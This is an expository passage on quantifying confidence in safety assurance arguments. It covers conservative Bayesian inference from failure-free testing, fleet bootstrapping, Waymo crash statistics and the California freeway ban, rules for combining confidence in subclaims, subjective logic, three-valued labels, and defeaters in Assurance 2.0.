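Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two should fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, probably because some inputs are hard for everybody. If joint failures happened once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred years of testing would probably include none. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

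Butler and Finelli conclude that testing cannot quantify such low failure rates, and that experiments cannot validate a model that would make up for this limit. They seem to be right about testing alone. Their conclusion implies that anyone who believes aircraft software is safe enough needs reasons besides testing, not that the software is dangerous.

### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers who have reviewed a system's design, analysed its hazards and perhaps proved theorems about its software have reasons besides testing for confidence in it. Turning those reasons into a prior is difficult because the engineers have to make up most of its details, and these can change the answer.

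Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking for less. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use a version that works like this:

1. The engineers state their probability, P, that the system has no faults that could cause a dangerous failure. Suppose it is 90% for the pump.
2. They say nothing about how often the pump would fail if it did have such a fault.
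3. They test the pump for T hours, and it does not fail.
4. For each possible failure rate λ of a faulty pump, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of another t hours without failure:

   [P + (1 − P)e^(−λ(T + t))] / [P + (1 − P)e^(−λT)].

5. They find the λ that makes this probability lowest, and claim only that lowest value.

Suppose the test lasts 1,000 hours and the engineers want to know how likely the pump is to get through the next 5,000. The worst λ is then about one failure in 2,700 hours. Imagine 100 pump designs, of which 90 are free of dangerous faults and ten fail at this rate. All 90 good designs pass the test, and so do about seven of the ten faulty ones. About 91 of these 97 designs, or 94%, also get through the next 5,000 hours. With the ignorant prior, the figure would be 17%.

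The worst case is a fault rare enough to have escaped the test but frequent enough to cause a failure soon afterwards. Designs that fail once in 100 hours would almost certainly have failed the test. Designs that fail once in 100,000 hours would pass it, but most of them would also run for the next 5,000 hours without failing.

The next table gives the prior confidence that engineers need if they want to be 95% confident of no failure in a future period.

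| Length of future period, compared with the failure-free period | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 10 times as long | 93% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

For the longest period, the test adds almost no confidence, so the engineers need nearly as much before the test as they want after it. Even in the pump example, they could have claimed 90% confidence without testing, because a pump without faults never fails. The 1,000 hours of testing reduced their doubt from 10% to 6%.

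Few engineers would claim to be 90% sure that a complicated system has no dangerous faults, but they can start instead from their confidence in a limit on its failure rate. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give an example in which assessors are 80% confident that a system causes an accident on at most one mission in 100,000. The assessors need about 1,000 accident-free missions before they can put the average risk, in the worst case, at one in 10,000. A stricter limit with the same 80% confidence would hardly change the early figures.

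### Bootstrapping

A manufacturer can put a few pumps into service before it has confidence in the product's whole lifetime, then use their operating record to justify a longer period of use or a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping. The confidence horizon is their term for the amount of future operation that the record supports.

Suppose again that prior confidence is about 92%, so that each failure-free hour justifies five more hours of operation. If the number of pumps stays the same, two months without failure justify ten more months of operation, and a year justifies five more years.

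A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If the factory adds pumps at a constant rate, total operation increases with the square of the elapsed time. Reaching six times the operation so far (the past plus five times as much) therefore takes √6 times as long, or about 2.45 times. After one year, the record supports about 1.45 more years. In a simulation, a fourfold increase in production after five years cut the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5, and the horizon took three years to recover. A manufacturer that finds such a drop unacceptable can increase production in smaller steps.

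Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, with strong prior confidence and bootstrapping, around 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to put the first few airliners of a type into service. That much testing is feasible and resembles what careful companies already do.

Bootstrapping limits how many pumps are in use when a fault first appears, but it doesn't make a faulty pump safer. The limit only helps if somebody then stops or repairs the pumps, and the first patients still bear the risk. A single dangerous failure also refutes the belief that the design has no dangerous faults, so the 90% confidence in that belief drops to zero and the manufacturer needs a new argument.

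### Where the prior comes from

The whole method depends on P, and the failure-free test cannot supply it, since the engineers would then be counting the same evidence twice.

The record of earlier products made in the same way is one source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n products out of n have succeeded, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and a company would need 98 to reach 99%. A product counts as a success if it meets the required failure rate, but when that rate is very low, nobody can confirm this until the product has been in use for a very long time. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and they knew of no way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

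Good engineering practice is another source, but its record is mixed. Bishop and colleagues mention two systems that were expensive to develop and verify. Early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the control system of the first Ariane 5 was certain to destroy the rocket.

Formal proof can justify a higher P for small, well-understood programs. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for such programs, but that no examples existed yet. Years of random testing have since found no bugs in the verified middle part of the CompCert compiler, which suggests that a few examples now exist.

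Western aviation authorities rely on standards for the development process, while Britain's nuclear regulator also wants independent checks, including statistical testing. A British guideline from the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues consider the nuclear approach more realistic, but it is easier to follow in a nuclear plant, where each protection system is one of several layers, so none has to be nearly perfect.

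### Driverless cars

Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used a slightly higher death rate and got 275 million. Some of their other estimates ran to hundreds of billions of miles, and they calculated that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. GlobalSpec reported Paddock as saying then that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million.

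*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, objects that this approach considers only a car's mileage, when nobody would build a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence in advance. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, assessors who start out 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than the target need only 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it meets the target. That is a quarter of the distance needed without the initial confidence, but it is still a lot of driving to gain five percentage points.

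Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%, or about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% rarer.

Waymo's record includes 180 crashes, which makes the statistics easier than for a failure-free record because analysts can estimate a rate directly. The record does not settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths, because deaths are much rarer and Waymo's comparison combines them with serious injuries.

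The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), analysed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, it found 68% fewer than for human drivers. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Together, the two analyses are good evidence that the cars crash less than people do on the city streets where Waymo operates.

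On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had already paused them once that year, after similar incidents in May, and made changes before resuming them starting in late July. The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite those changes.

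Waymo says that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so if we counted only crashes, driving through a closure would count as a success. The benchmark Waymo uses to compare its cars with human drivers also covers only surface streets, not freeways.

Even if some of these incidents had ended in crashes, the average might hardly have changed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car meets a closure once in 100,000 miles, drives into it every time, and injures somebody one time in 1,000. This would add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles to a rate of 0.67. The increase would be too small to notice in the total, even though the car would endanger road workers every time it met a closure.

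The average supports a claim about total harm. California's regulators were concerned with whether Waymo had controlled a particular hazard, and a good average can coexist with an uncontrolled hazard. More miles on city streets would do little to support the claim about closures. Waymo would do better to stage a few hundred different closures on a test track. The department has said its restrictions will stay until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

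### Assumptions behind a clean record

Every calculation above assumes that the test setting represents the setting of use. Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so its total mileage is a poor guide to freeway safety. Evidence from one setting can still be useful in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a case in which assessors start with 80% confidence in a driverless car. After 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting, their confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 90%, and more of them barely increase it. The calculation also assumes that the car is probably no more likely to fail in the new setting than in the old one, and someone has to justify that assumption.

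Tests must also differ enough from one another, because a thousand infusions of the same fluid at the same speed provide little more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. A very long run of successes can eventually reduce these assessors' confidence, since it may mean only that the tests are too much alike. This never happens if they think the system may have no faults at all.

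The system must also stay the same. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Strictly, every update resets the count to zero. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying over evidence from before a change, some of which assume that the change was an improvement. Engineers usually believe their own repairs are improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad it might be. Waymo's changes after May may have made its cars safer, but the cars still drove into construction zones.

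Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. If engineers notice only a fraction d of them, the 95% bound rises from 3/T to 3/(dT), so missing half of the failures doubles it. On the ward with the masked alarm, a nurse who hears only the battery warning may never learn that air reached the patient, and the hospital will record the infusion as successful. On the roads, around half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS. American rules require driverless car companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. A company that counts only crashes will also miss a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone because the workers are at lunch.

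## Combining confidence across an argument

Engineers who count doubt as part of a system's risk need a figure for their confidence in the whole argument, but they usually have figures only for its parts. For example, they can use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate their confidence in one claim about the pump's clamp from a failure-free test, but the top claim also depends on the air detector, the battery alarm and several side-claims. The right way to combine the figures depends on why the argument has several parts.

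In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby apply seven rules to an example in which assessors have confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in three subclaims.

| Why there are three subclaims | Rule | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how the doubts are related | Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
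| All must be true, and each builds on the ones before | Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| They cover separate, equally important parts of the problem | Average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 |
| They cover separate parts that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the problem | Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 |
| They support the same claim, and the strongest covers everything the others do | Maximum | Largest of the three | 0.90 |
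| They support the same claim and fail independently | Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |

The chain also needs the confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true (0.89) and in the third if the first two are true (0.95).

The remaining doubt is 150 times larger under the first rule (45%) than under the last (0.3%). Few assessors would misjudge a single subclaim by that much, so the choice of rule can matter more than the accuracy of the inputs.

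### When every part must be true

The sum of doubts rule applies the earlier inequality for residual doubts to the premises of a deductive step. Adding the doubts counts any overlap more than once, so the rule gives a lower bound on confidence. The bound is exact if no two premises can be false together.

The product rule assumes that learning whether one premise is true would not change the probability of the others. The probability that they are all true is then the product of their probabilities. Even without this assumption, the confidence that all three premises are true must lie between 0.55 and 0.80. The upper limit is the probability of the least probable premise, which the probability of all three being true cannot exceed.

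Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a fragment of a safety case for an AI model, which argues that criminals could not use the model to make cyberattacks much worse. The fragment has seven components. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. By the product rule, the required confidence c satisfies

c⁷ = 0.95, so c = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993.

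Using the sum of doubts, dividing a total doubt of 5% equally among the seven components allows about 0.7% each, which gives almost the same answer. A case with 100 components would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future, though they note that an argument with several independent lines of support might do better.

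Bloomfield and Rushby proposed these two rules but no longer recommend them for general use. Both reduce the calculated confidence with every layer of the argument, so the top claim of a large case always gets a low figure, largely regardless of how the argument is structured. For instance, a second test method adds another premise, which lowers the calculated confidence even if the method was added to make up for weaknesses in the first.

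The product is still right for one part of the cyberattack case. The claim there is that the developer will take the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack, and it has three subclaims:

- *Detection:* monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- *Revision:* the developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- *Removal:* the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

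These are not independent, since nobody can respond to an attack that nobody has noticed. But the chain rule of probability does not require independence:

P(all three) = P(detection) × P(revision, given detection) × P(removal, given both).

The wording of the subclaims already includes the conditions. The revision subclaim, for example, concerns what happens once the developer has detected an attack. With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%, the product is about 22%, which Bloomfield and Rushby point out is exact in this case. The sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero, because the doubts add up to 115%.

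### When several methods support one claim

Engineers often check the same thing in two ways. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, they want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging routines, which a fault might switch on again. Testing gives 95% confidence that there is none, and static analysis, in which a tool examines the program without running it, gives 90%.

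They picture all the ways in which the claim could be false as a space of concerns. Each method eliminates some of them, and a concern remains only if both methods miss it. If they miss things independently, the remaining doubt is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005,

so confidence is 99.5%. This is the product of doubts.

The step also needs a side-claim that the methods are diverse and independent. If the engineers are 90% confident in that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply again and get about 89.5%. This is odd because testing alone gave 95%, so adding a second method seems to have lowered the engineers' confidence by more than five percentage points.

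The multiplication counts a failure of independence as a loss of all support. But if the two methods turn out to have the same blind spots, the engineers still have their tests, and at worst the static analysis adds nothing. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99.

The figure of 89.5% is a safe minimum, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to buy the static analysis tool.

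Complete dependence is rare, and a small shared weakness is more likely. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the engineers have misunderstood how the program starts up, and that this would defeat both methods. The doubts are still 5% and 10% overall, but two percentage points of each now come from the same mistake. The combined doubt is

0.02 + (0.03 × 0.08) / 0.98 ≈ 0.022,

over four times the 0.5% calculated before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared mistake.

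Multiplying doubts can also count the same belief twice. If the engineers were already 80% sure that the program had no unreachable code, their odds were 4 to 1. Testing alone would raise the odds to 19 to 1 (95%), a factor of 4.75, and static analysis alone would raise them to 9 to 1 (90%), a factor of 2.25. Using both gives odds of 4 × 4.75 × 2.25, or about 43 to 1 (97.7%). Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence, which is too high because both methods' figures already include the engineers' initial 80% confidence.

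For steps with complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which depend on which. Software uses it to calculate how evidence about one fact changes the probabilities of the others. In their example, a mistake in the specification misleads both the programmers and the people who decide what the correct test results should be, so faulty software can pass its tests. They admit that they made up the probabilities, and think drawing the network is useful mainly because it makes people consider how the parts depend on each other.

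### When the parts cover different hazards

For an argument divided by hazard, component or operating condition, Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average. In one example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three subclaims, the average is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.905.

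They multiply this by 99% confidence in the side-claim that the division is complete, and get 89.6%.

The weighted average comes from the law of total probability, which applies when exactly one of several situations will occur. A hospital could use it if it didn't know whether the next infusion would be clear or milky, and had different confidence in the air detector for each. But a claim that *every* hazard is under control cannot be more probable than the least probable of the claims about individual hazards. In the example, confidence can therefore be no more than 80%, but the weighted average is over 90%.

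The average estimates how likely the pump is to cope with the next hazard that arises, which may be useful to a hospital estimating total harm. However, the top claim of the invented pump case is that each hazard carries a risk below the limit. The average is the wrong rule for that claim because it can mask an uncontrolled hazard, as Waymo's average crash rate masked one at construction sites.

A simple check is that confidence in a claim should not exceed confidence in any subclaim that must be true for the claim to be true. Multiplying doubts can give more confidence that a program has no unreachable code than each method gives alone, because the program may well have none even if the testing was poor. The same calculation does not suit the claim that all of a pump's hazards are under control, because that claim is false if air in the line is not controlled.

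### Twelve methods put to the test

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian belief networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim, or a related approach.

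The proposers had mostly shown that their method gave a plausible answer for one example. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then changed some of the inputs and looked for an implausible answer. They kept the proposers' own weights and formulas as far as possible, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the method. They found implausible answers for nine of the 12 methods. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and they judged the third's example unsuitable.

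In many of the counterexamples, good evidence about some hazards hides bad evidence about another. One method, which scores how well the evidence supports a claim, gave 0.801 for a system with 21 well-controlled hazards. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the proof about one hazard was useless because somebody had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover. They cut the score for that hazard from 0.80 to 0.05, and the overall score fell only to 0.765.

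They next combined 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the score fell to 0.079, but this appears to be a mistake, because 0.079 is the total for the three remaining hazards divided by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555, which is still a large drop when only the labels changed.

Another method had the opposite fault. It effectively multiplied the assessors' beliefs together, so small doubts combined into a large one. In a case with 20 hazards, the assessors were certain that the developers had controlled four, and had very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about three. The method still gave "very low" confidence that the system was safe.

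The most striking result was that confidence in the system's safety depended very little on confidence that the hazard list was complete. In the original example, the assessors were 85% confident that the list was complete, and a Bayesian network gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Raising the 85% to 99.9% increased confidence in safety to 90.0%. Lowering it to 0.1%, which would mean the assessors were almost sure that the analysts had missed a hazard, reduced confidence in safety only to 86.4%.

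The cause was a small table of probabilities inside the network, which gave the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list was incomplete. The method's designers had called the table "very arbitrary" and said that experts should discuss it in practice, so a better table might have fixed this example. But an assessor who saw only the reasonable-sounding result of 89.5% would have had no reason to suspect the table.

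In another method, assessors filled in a questionnaire about the hazard log. Graydon and Holloway imagined a log written by one hopelessly incompetent engineer and checked by another. It would score very highly, because the assessors could truthfully answer that the checker was independent, that there were records of who had attended the workshops, and that there was information about the engineers' competence.

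Only two of the 12 methods came with any empirical test. For one, 31 students judged simple arguments, and their judgements differed from the calculated results by roughly one step on a verbal scale. Their repeated judgements of the same argument differed by about as much. This was a weak test because the researchers had used the same data to tune the method. For the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation, and 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate.

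Without disputing probability theory, Graydon and Holloway argue that the people who propose a method have to show that it works before anyone uses it to decide whether a system goes into service. They suggest checking whether different assessors get similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with higher figures later have fewer accidents.

### Should soundness come first?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these counterexamples involve arguments that assessors should already have rejected. In Assurance 2.0, assessors look for defeaters and decide whether the argument is sound before they calculate confidence. They would not accept a side-claim with 0.1% confidence as true, so they would never reach the calculation. Even if they did, the new method would give a sensible answer because it multiplies by confidence in the side-claim. With 90% confidence in the other premises,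 the result is 76.5% when confidence in the hazard list is 85%, 89.9% when it is 99.9%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

Checking soundness first removes the subclaims that assessors don't believe, but the average can still hide one that they only just believe. Suppose assessors accept a subclaim as true once they are 90% confident in it, and a system has 20 hazards. They are 99% confident that each of 19 hazards is under control and 90% confident about the last. Every subclaim passes, and the unweighted average is 98.6%. Yet the probability that all 20 hazards are under control is at most 90%, and about 74% if the subclaims are independent.

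The judgement of soundness is also uncertain, and it does not appear in the calculation. Suppose that when reviewers call an argument sound, they are right 95% of the time. If the calculation then gives 99.5%, this figure applies only to the arguments that really are sound, and overall confidence could be as low as

0.95 × 0.995 ≈ 0.945.

Most of the remaining doubt comes from the judgement that the assessors treated as settled. A 5% error rate may be too low, given how many fallacies reviewers have found in real safety arguments. Reviewers could estimate their own error rate by planting known flaws in old safety cases and counting how many their colleagues miss.

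Bloomfield and Rushby also answer a version of the relabelling objection. If assessors have 95% confidence in one subclaim and 50% in another, the average is 72.5%. If they split the first into ten subclaims of 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because confidence in each smaller part would be lower. That is plausible for a test campaign divided into ten short ones, but wrong for a hazard divided into ten variants. A hazard is under control only if all its variants are, so confidence in each variant should be at least as high as confidence in the whole. A better answer is to divide the original subclaim's weight among the ten parts, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

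Their report derives its rules carefully and works through examples, but it doesn't test whether assessors who use the rules reach better decisions. The new method is more coherent than several of the 12, but Graydon and Holloway's main complaint, that nobody has shown such figures to be trustworthy, applies to it too.

### Subjective logic

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An assessor might be 50% confident in a claim because a thousand tests split evenly for and against it, or because there have been no tests. Subjective logic, the main alternative to ordinary probability in this field, replaces the single figure with three that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. A fourth figure, the base rate, determines how to divide the uncertainty between belief and disbelief when someone needs an ordinary probability.

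Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how to calculate the figures from test results. With r successes and s failures,

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

In an example from Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, a car's vision system detected 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. If the system had detected 22 cones and missed one, its success rate would have been about the same, but belief would be 0.88, disbelief 0.04 and uncertainty 0.08. The formula bases uncertainty only on the number of tests. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add more uncertainty by hand because the test images may not represent real roads.

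In May 2026, Herd, Kelly and colleagues extended the approach to whole arguments in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they choose the rule according to why a claim has several supports. They use one operation if all the subclaims must be true and another if any one is enough. Other operations combine several sources of evidence for the same claim, and the choice among these depends on whether the sources are independent.

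They also attach a warrant to every step, made up of two opinions on how far to believe the conclusion, one if the premise is true and one if it is false. The warrant expresses the weakness of an inductive step as a number, so the step needs no side-claim to make it deductive. In their worked example, each warrant has belief 0.95 and uncertainty 0.05 if the premise is true, and the conclusion counts as false if the premise is false. Even with perfect evidence, the top claim gets a belief of only 0.86, with 0.14 uncertainty that comes entirely from the steps. With more realistic evidence, belief is 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. Reporting the three figures separately helps a manager decide what to do next, because more testing may reduce uncertainty, while disbelief suggests that something is wrong with the system.

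Subjective logic handles conflicting evidence less well. Graydon and Holloway tested an earlier version using the example of an airport X-ray machine. They imagined strong formal proofs that its software was correct (belief 0.95, uncertainty 0.05) and an equally strong failed test (disbelief 0.95, uncertainty 0.05). The combined opinion was 0.49 belief, 0.49 disbelief and only 0.03 uncertainty. Uncertainty fell because the rule treats two strong, contradictory results as a large amount of evidence. Adding a weak code inspection that found no problems then raised belief to 0.51. An engineer would want to know why the test failed, and should still want to know however much favourable evidence there is.

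Belief that the whole machine was safe stayed at 0.90 or higher throughout, because in the example either correct software or a working timer interlock was enough to make it safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby reject subjective logic for Assurance 2.0 because they think it tries to find flaws, establish soundness and measure strength all at once. In their method, assessors must explain a failed test before they calculate anything. That is safer, but people who use subjective logic could do the same. The three figures would still be useful afterwards for showing which claims have little evidence.

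Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their main operations assume independent evidence, and that real evidence is often dependent, for example when several measurements use the same dataset. Every step also needs its own pair of opinions, so a large case would need hundreds of opinions, many of them guesses. Herd and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners' main concern about quantitative methods was the extra effort, combined with poor guidance on using them.

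### Leaving the numbers out

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), mostly from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, prefer to label each claim true, false or uncertain rather than calculate confidence. Assessors may call a claim true only if the evidence is consistent and representative, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and they trust its source and methods. They may also assume a claim is true if somebody can enforce it or detect when it stops being true.

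A claim takes the label determined by its subclaims if its side-claim is true. If the side-claim is false or uncertain, the claim is uncertain, however good the subclaims are. In the example of the doubtful hazard list, this rule would make the safety of the system "uncertain", which is much more sensible than 86%.

Hafver and colleagues also give a numerical version of the rule, which assigns the claim a probability of 0.5 whenever the side-claim fails. They warn against using it because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. The warning seems justified, since this version gives 94.6% for the testing and static analysis example, while the same inputs gave 89.5% by multiplication and 99% when the engineers could fall back on their tests.

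The labels also have a drawback. One uncertain claim is usually enough to make the top claim uncertain, and Hafver and colleagues say that nobody should accept an argument whose top claim is uncertain. A pump with one minor open question would get the same label as a pump that nobody had tested. Assessors would still need to judge how much each open question matters, and rough numbers are useful for that. They can apply the appropriate rule to the highest and lowest plausible confidence for each subclaim, then investigate the subclaims that change the result most.

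## Searching for reasons the argument might fail

Assessors can include only the doubts that somebody has raised, whichever rule they use to combine their confidence. No calculation would have revealed the toxic tubing or the masked alarm in the invented pump. Someone has to go through the argument looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards, because a defeater can make an argument fail much as a hazard can make a system harm someone. They want the people who write a safety case to look for defeaters themselves, because people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe.

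### Three kinds of defeater

*Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, illustrates three ways an argument might fail, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, the conclusion is false. If Tweety is a bat, the premise is false. If Tweety is a chick of a species that flies, the premise is true but the conclusion is in doubt. The table gives the usual names for these three kinds of defeater, with examples from the pump.

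| Defeater | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The air detector senses every dangerous bubble, *unless* the drug is milky |
| Undermining | Evidence | The clamp closed in every test, *but* the engineers tested an older clamp |
| Undercutting | The link from the support to the claim | The safeguards control all three listed hazards, so the pump is safe, *unless* the analysts missed a hazard |

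Each reason for doubt calls for a different response. If the detector misses bubbles in milky drugs, the manufacturer has to change the pump or restrict its use. If the engineers tested the wrong clamp, the current one may be fine, but they need to test it. If the analysts may have missed a hazard, somebody has to look for further hazards.

Whether an objection counts as rebutting or undercutting depends partly on how the argument is written. In Assurance 2.0, the step from claims about three hazards to the claim that the pump is safe has a side-claim that there are no other hazards. A fourth hazard then rebuts the side-claim instead of undercutting the step.

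A reviewer can go through a case asking what would make each claim false, each piece of evidence worthless and each step unreliable. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes software to help with this. Its example is a case meant to convince a father that Tim, a student, will drive the father's teenage son safely to a football game. The case claims that Tim has had no accidents, but a testimonial mentions a minor one. Tim's licence may also come from a different state, and nothing in the case concerns the condition of the car.

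Users of the software record the object, property and environment that each statement describes. The software turns these records into logical rules and checks them for gaps and contradictions. It could probably expose the accident and the licence, because both involve a mismatch between statements in the case. It would detect the missing car only if somebody thought to add a rule that a safe journey requires a sound car.

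### What happens to a defeater

Suppose a nurse on the pump's review team reads that the air alarm sounded in every bubble test, and wonders whether it would sound with every drug. In Assurance 2.0 she can attach a doubt to the claim, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until someone addresses the doubt, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim of the case.

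An engineer then investigates. He may find that the worry is groundless, or he may make it more specific: the detector works by shining light through the line, so it cannot sense bubbles in a milky drug. He gives this defeater a supporting argument and evidence of its own, as he would for any other claim. There are three possible outcomes:

- *Refuted.* In tests with a milky drug, the alarm sounds every time. The defeater no longer affects the case, but the engineers keep it as a comment for later reviewers who have the same worry.
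- *Sustained.* The alarm stays silent. The manufacturer has to change the case and probably the pump, perhaps by fitting a detector that uses ultrasound. It then marks the defeater as addressed and explains what changed.
- *Accepted.* The alarm misses only bubbles too small to do much harm. The manufacturer leaves the detector alone and records a residual doubt, with its reasons for thinking that the risk is tolerable.

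People can also raise defeaters against defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, imagine an electrician who argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. A reviewer objects that any of the three might fail soon. The electrician replies that the bulb is an LED, which will last for years. This only partly answers the objection, because the switch or the wiring could still fail, so the claim that the light works remains unsupported. The electrician would do better to rewrite the case to cover future use.

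Bloomfield and colleagues' software treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. They prefer this to having reviewers tick the steps they accept, because a defeater comes with a reason. The drawback is that a step that ten experts have examined looks the same on the diagram as one that nobody has read.

Outside Assurance 2.0, engineers often record defeaters in their own way. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for a good record, including who raised the doubt, what prompted it, where it applies, why it matters and what risk remains after the repair. They warn that poor records make it easier to game an audit. Defeaters also need dates and version numbers, because changes to a pump may make an earlier answer wrong.

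### Why "unsupported" does not mean "false"

Assurance 2.0 labels each claim true, false or unsupported. Until someone tests the detector with a milky drug, nobody knows whether the defeater is right, so the claim about the detector should be labelled unsupported rather than false.

Even a true defeater often does not show that the claim is false. If the engineers tested an older clamp, the current clamp may still close every time. A claim can also be true when one of its subclaims is false, even if the subclaims together would guarantee it. For example, the subclaim that there are no other hazards is false because the pump's casing has a rough edge, but the pump is still acceptably safe. Concluding from a false subclaim that the claim is false is the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

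Assessors can call a claim false if evidence contradicts it, as when the alarm fails a test, or if a true defeater states the exact opposite of the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of defeater an exact defeater.

If a safety claim is unsupported, a hospital should not use the pump yet, much as if the claim were false. The manufacturer has to find out why the claim is unsupported. If nobody has finished investigating the defeater, the manufacturer should do that next. If the defeater is true, the manufacturer needs to repair the case and possibly the pump.

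### Eliminative argumentation

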